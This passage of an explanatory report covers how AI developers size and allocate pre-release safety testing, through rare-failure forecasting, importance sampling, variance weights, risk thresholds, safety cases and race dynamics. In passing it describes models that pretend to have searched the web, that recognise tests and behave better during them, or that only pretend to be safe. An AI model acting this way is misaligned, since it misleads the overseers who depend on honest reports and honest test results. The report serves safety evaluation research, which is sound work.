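| 10,000 | 63% | 0.75% | $11.4 million |
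| 30,000 | 95% | 0.1% | $17.1 million |

If the fault appeared only once in 100 million attempts, 30,000 attempts would be worth about $5,400, a tenth of their cost at the benchmark price.

Small trials can also mislead a developer about its safeguards. In another of Srivastava's invented scenarios, reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they check. The company needs to stop 75% of unsafe refunds. In a pilot with 300 refunds a day, reviewers check them all and so stop 85% of the unsafe ones. At 1,644 a day, they can check only about a third and stop 31%.

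### Replaying real conversations

Testers usually choose difficult or hostile prompts, so the failure rate they measure isn't the rate ordinary users will see. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate the rate in use by giving a new model the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and having it write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

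Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. It did better mainly on behaviours whose rates had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

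The researchers' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

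OpenAI has started using the method in its safety reviews before release. It suits events like A better than events like C. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear among a million simulated ones. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

### Forecasting from near misses

Some methods estimate the rate of failures that no test has produced. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still have a small chance of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each prompt in a small test set and extrapolates from the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. (Erik Jones is not the economist who estimated what society should spend.)

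They assume that the logarithm of the highest chance that any one prompt works follows a power law in the number of prompts. For example, suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works once in a million attempts and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in size by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most effective of 10,000 would work about once in 460 attempts, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 60.

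To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

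A factor of ten is a large error for a developer that needs a probability for its event table, but these forecasts can still alert it to a failure that ordinary testing would miss. The experiments also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but someone trying to misuse a model can change tactics after each refusal.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious problem with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and forecast the highest chance, for any one prompt, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such a forecast can fail when a small test set contains no examples of the rare kind of prompt that causes the worst results. In the earlier experiment, the prompts for each substance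 all came from one instruction to one model, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the forecast is more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also reduced the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training cut the error for one small model by a median factor of only 3.3.

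### Making rare failures common

Testers can also make a failure more frequent and then correct the estimate to account for it, which is called importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was a thousand times less likely from the original, the estimated rate for the original is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000.

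The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues also tried 313 harmful requests on the model Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testers can learn little about other wordings from even a very precise estimate for one.

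Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It scores how severe each answer is, keeps the prompts with the worst results, creates similar prompts and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long answers, with as few as 200 attempts. But they generate the prompts by a mathematical rule, and they warn that the probabilities don't apply to real use.

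### Estimating risk from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to estimate the risk of catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, its researchers Wu and Hilton (2024) began with a much simpler problem: estimating how often a given token would be a small language model's most likely output. They compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. One extrapolation method splits the activity for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 10,000 inputs provide 100 million combinations. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which is often not quite true.

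The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how many fewer samples testers might need if they understood the model. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the combined probability is one in 10¹⁸. Testers could estimate this from about three million samples by measuring each condition separately, but they would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe the catastrophe directly. If the conditions had a common cause, though, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

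An inaccurate estimate might still be useful. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a model that was only pretending to be safe would cause catastrophes far more often than a safe one, because a catastrophic plan is too complicated to produce by accident. A rough estimate could therefore be enough to distinguish the two.

The work is still far from use on frontier models. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in the same article that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. It later aimed to match ordinary random sampling, and in 2025 it made progress on random networks and on trained two-layer networks. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan as training a model until the estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably low.

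All these methods can overestimate or underestimate, and which error is preferable depends on the cost of each. In the hidden-fault example, missing a fault costs $900 million more than repairing it would have, while a needless repair costs $100 million, so the developer should be more willing to accept an overestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports the same trade-off in experiments on small models. The paper's new method was usually more accurate when both kinds of error counted about equally, but Wu and Hilton's combination method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted much more.

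### Why tests understate what a model can do

A test for a dangerous ability usually gives a lower bound, because a model can fail a task it is capable of but can rarely complete one it isn't capable of. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this with a model in which the true level of danger is *y* and the threshold the developer cares about is *T*. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they miss a model above the threshold is

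*e*<sup>−*k*(*y* − *T*)</sup>

where *k* is their sensitivity. With *k* = 1, they would miss a model one level above the threshold 37% of the time and a model three levels above it 5% of the time. The tests are least reliable just after a model crosses the threshold, when a warning would be most useful.

Limiting the compute used in a test can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures cyber tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and reports the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer with an eight-hour threshold would have released such a model as safe after the cheaper test, but added safeguards after the more expensive one.

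The larger token limit also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra compute. A developer that stays with its old limit to save money or keep results comparable will underestimate new models by more than it underestimated old ones.

Extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, but on a set of healthcare questions every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI therefore plans to raise the limit until a model's results stop improving. A higher limit leaves fewer tokens for repeated attempts. Five billion tokens would cover 2,000 attempts at the lower limit or 100 at the higher one. The 2,000 attempts would measure the success rate more precisely, but only for a model that had to stop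 too soon.

Models that recognise tests and behave better during them also lower the detection rate. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it identified about 99% or more of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. But if the hidden fault failed to appear in half the tests that would otherwise reveal it, the detection rate would fall from 80% to 40% and the value of the test from $9.5 million to $2.3 million. Repeating a test that the model always recognises would not raise the detection rate.

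### The losses that testing can cause

In 2026, tests themselves caused some incidents of the kind they were meant to prevent, including the break-in at Hugging Face and those that followed Irregular's configuration error. The three break-ins that Anthropic found amount to about one per 47,000 test runs. At that rate, 15,000 runs would cause an average of 0.3 break-ins. But the risk depends heavily on the setup, because one error can expose every run that shares that setup.

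A developer should subtract these losses from the value of a test:

net value = value of information − cost of the test − expected loss from testing

If a round of tests had a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, its expected loss would be $5 million. The test that detects 80% of faults would still be worth $4.5 million before its other costs, but the one that detects 30% would cause more expected loss than it prevents.

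Cheaper tests may be more dangerous. Axios reported that one company told the head of an evaluation firm he needn't buy unpublished software flaws for a new benchmark, because the company's model could search for new ones on the open internet. This would save the price of the flaws but give a model built to find weaknesses access to other people's systems. Importance sampling raises a similar concern because it deliberately causes many severe failures, which may be dangerous even in a test. Schwarzer and Niekum chose to extrapolate from near misses partly for this reason. The danger is greater when testing agents with internet access, which could do damage before anyone intervened, than when testing a model whose unsafe answers are read only by a tester.

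A developer can reduce the danger by simulating the outside world. Williams and colleagues tested coding agents with a second model that imitated the responses of the agents' tools, drawing on past records and a copy of the code. Another model, asked to tell simulated runs from real ones, was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Because the simulation relies partly on earlier runs, it is less useful when a new model does something that earlier models didn't.

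## Setting the budget and deciding on release

A developer should keep testing until the last dollar spent reduces its weighted loss by just one dollar. Weighted loss is the expected loss plus whatever amount the developer adds for the spread of possible losses. Spending includes the cost of delay and of any damage the tests cause. A risk-neutral developer adds nothing for spread, so the rule becomes the usual comparison of testing costs with expected losses.

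On expected loss alone, the test that detects 80% of hidden faults was worth $9.5 million. It also cuts C's probability from one in 5,000 to one in 25,000, which lowers the standard deviation of the whole release from $1,421 million to about $648 million. The value of that reduction depends on the weight:

| Weight on spread | Value of the narrower spread | Total value of the test |
|---|---|---|
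| None | $0 | $9.5 million |
| Expected utility, $1 trillion firm, *R* = 2 | $1.6 million | $11 million |
| Three standard deviations | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

The $2.3 billion figure holds only if the developer would otherwise release the model unrepaired. A developer that disliked spread so much would instead spend $100 million retraining every model, faulty or not, which would bring its total weighted cost to about $550 million. Retraining only after an alarm would bring that cost to about $2 billion, because the test misses a fifth of the faults. A heavy enough weight on spread can therefore make a test worthless, because the developer would retrain the model whatever the result.

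### The best budget when returns diminish

Often there is no single repair to buy, and a developer can lower the risk only by testing more and fixing what it finds. Suppose that spending *c* million dollars this way multiplies C's probability by *e*<sup>−*c*/5</sup>, so that every $3.5 million halves it. A risk-neutral developer then minimizes

*c* + 20*e*<sup>−*c*/5</sup>

The next dollar prevents 4*e*<sup>−*c*/5</sup> dollars of expected loss, which falls to exactly one dollar when *c* is 5 ln 4, or $6.9 million. The other weights give larger budgets:

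| Weight on spread | Best budget | C's remaining probability | Best budget if returns are slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.9 million | 1 in 20,000 | $5 million |
| Expected utility, $1 trillion firm, *R* = 2 | $7.4 million | 1 in 22,000 | $5.5 million |
| Insurers' 0.33 standard deviations | $30 million | 1 in 2.2 million | $59 million |
| Three standard deviations | $42 million | 1 in 21 million | $243 million |

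Charging for three standard deviations made the single test about 240 times as valuable, but it makes the best budget only six times as large. With exponential returns, multiplying the value of safety by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the best budget. Each doubling adds $3.5 million, so a 240-fold increase adds about $27 million, bringing the budget to $34 million. The other $8 million of the best budget arises because the standard deviation falls more slowly than the probability, so further cuts in the probability lose their value more slowly.

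For the same reason, a risk-neutral developer with exponential returns should never spend more than about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss it is trying to prevent, however effective its tests are. If it counted only its own $2 million expected loss from C, it would spend nothing, because the first dollar would reduce that loss by only 40 cents.

Exponential returns are plausible if every fault has a steady chance of discovery. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study repeated testing in which each unresolved attack has at least a probability ε of being found in each round. After *t* rounds, the chance that a given attack is still open is at most (1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup>. If there are a thousand possible attacks and ε is 1%, then 991 rounds are enough for a 95% chance of closing them all. Two thousand attacks would need only 69 more rounds.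 But the proof assumes that every repair works, that no later update undoes it, and that the list of attacks is fixed. If the list keeps growing, as it does when models accept longer inputs, the developer may eventually close each attack and still have some open at any given time.

Testers will probably find the easy faults first, so risk would fall more slowly as testing continues. Suppose the rate of discovery varies from fault to fault but has the same average as before. C's probability might then be multiplied by 1/(1 + *c*/5), which is exact if the rates follow an exponential distribution. After $20 million of testing, a fifth of the original risk would remain, compared with 2% under exponential returns. The best budget would grow roughly with the square root of the value of safety rather than with its logarithm. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of cyber risk at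 companies that deploy AI, the best spending on defence also grows with the square root of the possible loss, and is zero if the loss is small enough. In the last column of the table, the largest budget is 49 times the smallest, so the weight matters far more when testing gets steadily harder.

The larger budgets also assume that testing can keep lowering the risk almost indefinitely. No one could confirm that C's probability was one in 21 million, and an error in the analysis behind such a figure would be much more likely than C itself. Suppose possible flaws in the analysis add 0.0001 to C's probability, as in the earlier correction, and testing can't remove that part. The best budget with three standard deviations would fall from $42 million to $32 million, and the standard deviation of the release would stay at about $1 billion. The developer would do better to spend any further money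 on a safeguard that limits the damage.

### Dividing the money among tests

Accounting for variance also changes which tests a developer buys. Suppose spending $3.5 million on tests for either B or C halves that event's probability, and the developer has $14 million for both. If it considered only expected loss, it would spend $7 million on each. With the expected-utility weight, it would move only about $250,000 from B to C. With either weight on standard deviation, it would spend all $14 million on C.

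Tests for C may well be less effective, because C is rare and testers can't observe it directly. A risk-neutral developer would start with whichever tests reduced the probability faster. A developer using the expected-utility weight would still start with C unless tests for B were at least 10% more effective. With a weight of three standard deviations, tests for B would have to be 53 times as effective to come first. A developer using that weight could pay for poor tests of a catastrophe while neglecting good tests of a more common harm.

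With no spending limit, the same developer would eventually test for both, spending $53 million on C and $30 million on B. C gets more than the $42 million in the earlier table because, once B is under control, C accounts for a larger share of the remaining spread.

Some of the money may be better spent after release. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender can pay to find weaknesses in advance, to repair them faster after an attack, or both. An attacker then decides how hard to search for weaknesses. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice is to fund both, only one, or neither. Faster repair may be worthwhile even if it leaves the probability of a break-in unchanged, because it ends the damage sooner.

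### Where the compute comes from

Even $42 million is about 0.4% of what Anthropic spent on research and development in half a year. Compute may be harder to find than money, since using more of it for safety leaves less for serving customers or building better models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of those two uses should be reduced.

In this model, a lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming the top experts. The danger of permanently losing control of it at any moment is

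(danger from the current model + danger from making it more capable) × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. A regulator chooses the split of compute that minimizes this probability, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how late each advance arrives.

Extra compute for safety research can come from customers, who lose service immediately, or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so each unit removes about 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the period ends. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute at that point, they lose so much by waiting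 that the extra compute should come from their share instead. Below 63.5%, it should come from capability research.

Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. Raising the safety share to a constant 15% would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Putting more than a third of compute into safety at the start and less later would cut it to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk throughout the rest of the period. If the initial probability were 25%, early spending would cut it to 14%.

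These figures depend on untested assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed how danger grows with capability. The 63.5% threshold also depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. If their benefit grows with the fourth root of the service they receive instead of the square root, the threshold rises to 240%, and capability research is the cheaper source no matter how much customers could use.

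The same happens if capability research already takes more than 64% of compute, which may be true of Anthropic. According to its prospectus, at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 served paying customers, although the rest includes free users and internal use as well as research. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. This is the closest available public figure for safety work, but it doesn't separate testing from other safety research.

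Gan's results also show that penalizing the spread of losses can work badly when a catastrophe is likely. Cutting the probability from 75% to 51% raises the variance by a third, because variance peaks at 50%. A regulator that added three standard deviations to the expected loss would rate a cut from 75% to 58% as slightly worse than doing nothing.

### What a week's delay has to achieve

Delaying release also costs money. If a model would add $500 million a year in revenue, each week of delay costs up to $9.6 million, so each week of testing should reduce weighted loss by at least that much. If each extra week of testing halved C's probability, the best delay would be about half a week for a risk-neutral developer, slightly longer with the expected-utility weight, seven weeks with the insurers' weight, and ten and a half weeks with three standard deviations.

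For a model worth ten times as much, a risk-neutral developer wouldn't wait, while one that added three standard deviations to its expected loss would still wait nearly seven weeks. The three working days that AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 are close to the risk-neutral answer for the less valuable model. The 20 business days in the European code would make sense for that model only if C were more dangerous than in the example, or if the developer gave substantial weight to the spread of losses.

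Lost revenue overstates what society loses from a delayed release, because customers can use another model in the meantime. A developer can also avoid some of the delay by testing the model during training.

### Comparing benefits with weighted loss

After testing, the developer could release the model if its benefits exceed the remaining weighted loss. Suppose the release would earn $300 million in profit. A risk-neutral developer would release the model even without testing, because the expected loss is only $50 million. A developer that adds three standard deviations to the expected loss would hold the untested model back, because its weighted loss is $4.3 billion. Spending $42 million on tests for C would lower the weighted loss to $456 million, nearly all of it from B, but that would still exceed the profit. Spending $84 million on tests for both events would lower it to $52 million,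 and the developer could then release the model.

The developer therefore has to set the budget and decide on release together, using the same weight for both. If it counts everyone's losses, it should also count everyone's benefits, which are harder to measure than profit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators set the benefit needed to outweigh one expected death by looking at aviation, measuring benefits there by company revenue. Koessler et al. doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

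### A fixed limit on severe harm

A developer could instead set the highest probability of severe harm it will accept. Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

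The upper limit, applied to C, would block the release until the developer had spent $3.5 million on testing. Reaching one in a million would take about $26 million, and the last dollar would prevent two cents of expected loss. If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten dollars of cost for each dollar of expected loss prevented, the developer would stop at about $18 million. So a fixed limit avoids an explicit variance weight, but it still implies an amount worth spending to prevent a dollar of expected loss, which is $50 at one in a million.

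Regulators disagree widely about where to set such limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Whoever sets a limit must also specify whether it applies to each release or to the whole year. If a developer releases ten models a year, a limit on each release allows ten times the yearly risk that the same limit on the whole year would. With C's original probability for each model, the yearly risk would be about 0.2%.

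Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step towards a harm, so that no single assessor can easily steer the overall estimate. They think current estimates are too unreliable for a risk threshold to settle a release alone. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which companies can test more reliably.

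Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), studies the combination of a limit on the monthly probability of catastrophe and a deadline for developing AI. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit of 1% a month for each company. A regulator can guarantee both the limit and the deadline only if safety research is productive enough to build the necessary knowledge in time. At the lowest productivity that would allow both, the total risk would be 8% and customers would lose 13% of five years' service. A pause late in development wouldn't help if the company had already exceeded the monthly limit.

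### Making the developer prove its case

A safety case is a developer's written argument that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume that the model is unsafe unless the argument convinces them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) outlines one in which the developer must show that the yearly probability of killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million. If C were such an event and the limit applied to each release, meeting it would cost $38 million in the exponential example, close to the budget with three standard deviations.

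Incident-free use alone could never prove that the risk was so low, because the proof would take 30 million years. The outlined case relies instead on the argument that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such a disaster. Buhl and colleagues expect this argument to fail as models improve. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards work or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to do harm, and no one has yet established methods for either.

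Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, where most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence, since a good one is hard to write and review. They also cost money to prepare, though mostly for companies with poor risk management. They are useful partly because the developer must state when its argument stops applying. The outlined case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new one.

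A developer can use different rules for different events. It could weigh A and B against the benefits of release, since it has some evidence about their probabilities, but require a safety case for C. No profit, however large, could then justify releasing a model without a convincing safety case for C.

### When a competitor may release first

A developer that waits can also lose its lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that delay releases for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race for a very large prize, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe may not make anyone wait.

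For example, suppose two sides are racing to deploy a system. Deployment costs $10 billion and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each side $1 trillion. If the catastrophe is counted, going first has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than $122 billion. But if the other side would deploy anyway, waiting doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe, so each side will try to go first for any prize above $11 billion. The cost of the catastrophe cancels out of that comparison, so making it ten times larger wouldn't change the $11 billion threshold. A penalty for the variance of that loss would also cancel out.

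A side that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system is five percentage points less likely to cause the catastrophe, it values going first at an extra $50 billion. A larger catastrophe would raise that amount.

The result depends on the rival deploying at the same time and with the same amount of testing. If waiting would persuade the rival to test for longer too, the cost of the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. The $11 billion figure also assumes that the winner takes the whole prize. If the loser kept 40% of it, neither side would rush for less than about $56 billion. Most model releases are closer to this second case, since several companies keep selling competing models. Tan proposes sharing the prize, or making whoever deploys first liable for twice the cost to one side, though no company could pay that much for a true catastrophe.

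Competitors also complicate fixed limits, because releasing a model may add little risk if a rival's model already makes C possible. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also take into account models they expect their rivals to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

### Signs that a developer is misusing the rule

The easiest way to misuse these calculations is to choose the weight after setting the budget. A developer that had already decided to spend $20 million on testing for C could justify that amount with a weight of 0.06 standard deviations. If it later wanted to spend $35 million, it could raise the weight to 0.8. Outsiders should be suspicious if the weight changes from one release to the next, or if the developer uses a large weight to defend its testing budget and then ignores spread when deciding whether to release the model.

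Other inputs can change the budget just as much. Counting only the company's own losses reduces the risk-neutral budget for C from $6.9 million to zero. If a new, lower estimate shortly before launch puts C's probability just under the limit, someone with no stake in the release date should give a second opinion. A developer can make such changes harder by recording, before testing begins, the weight, the maximum loss and whose losses it counts, and by publishing the budgets that several different weights would give.

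The developer should write down in advance which test results would make it delay or cancel the release. If no result would, it should budget only for tests that could lead to repairs.
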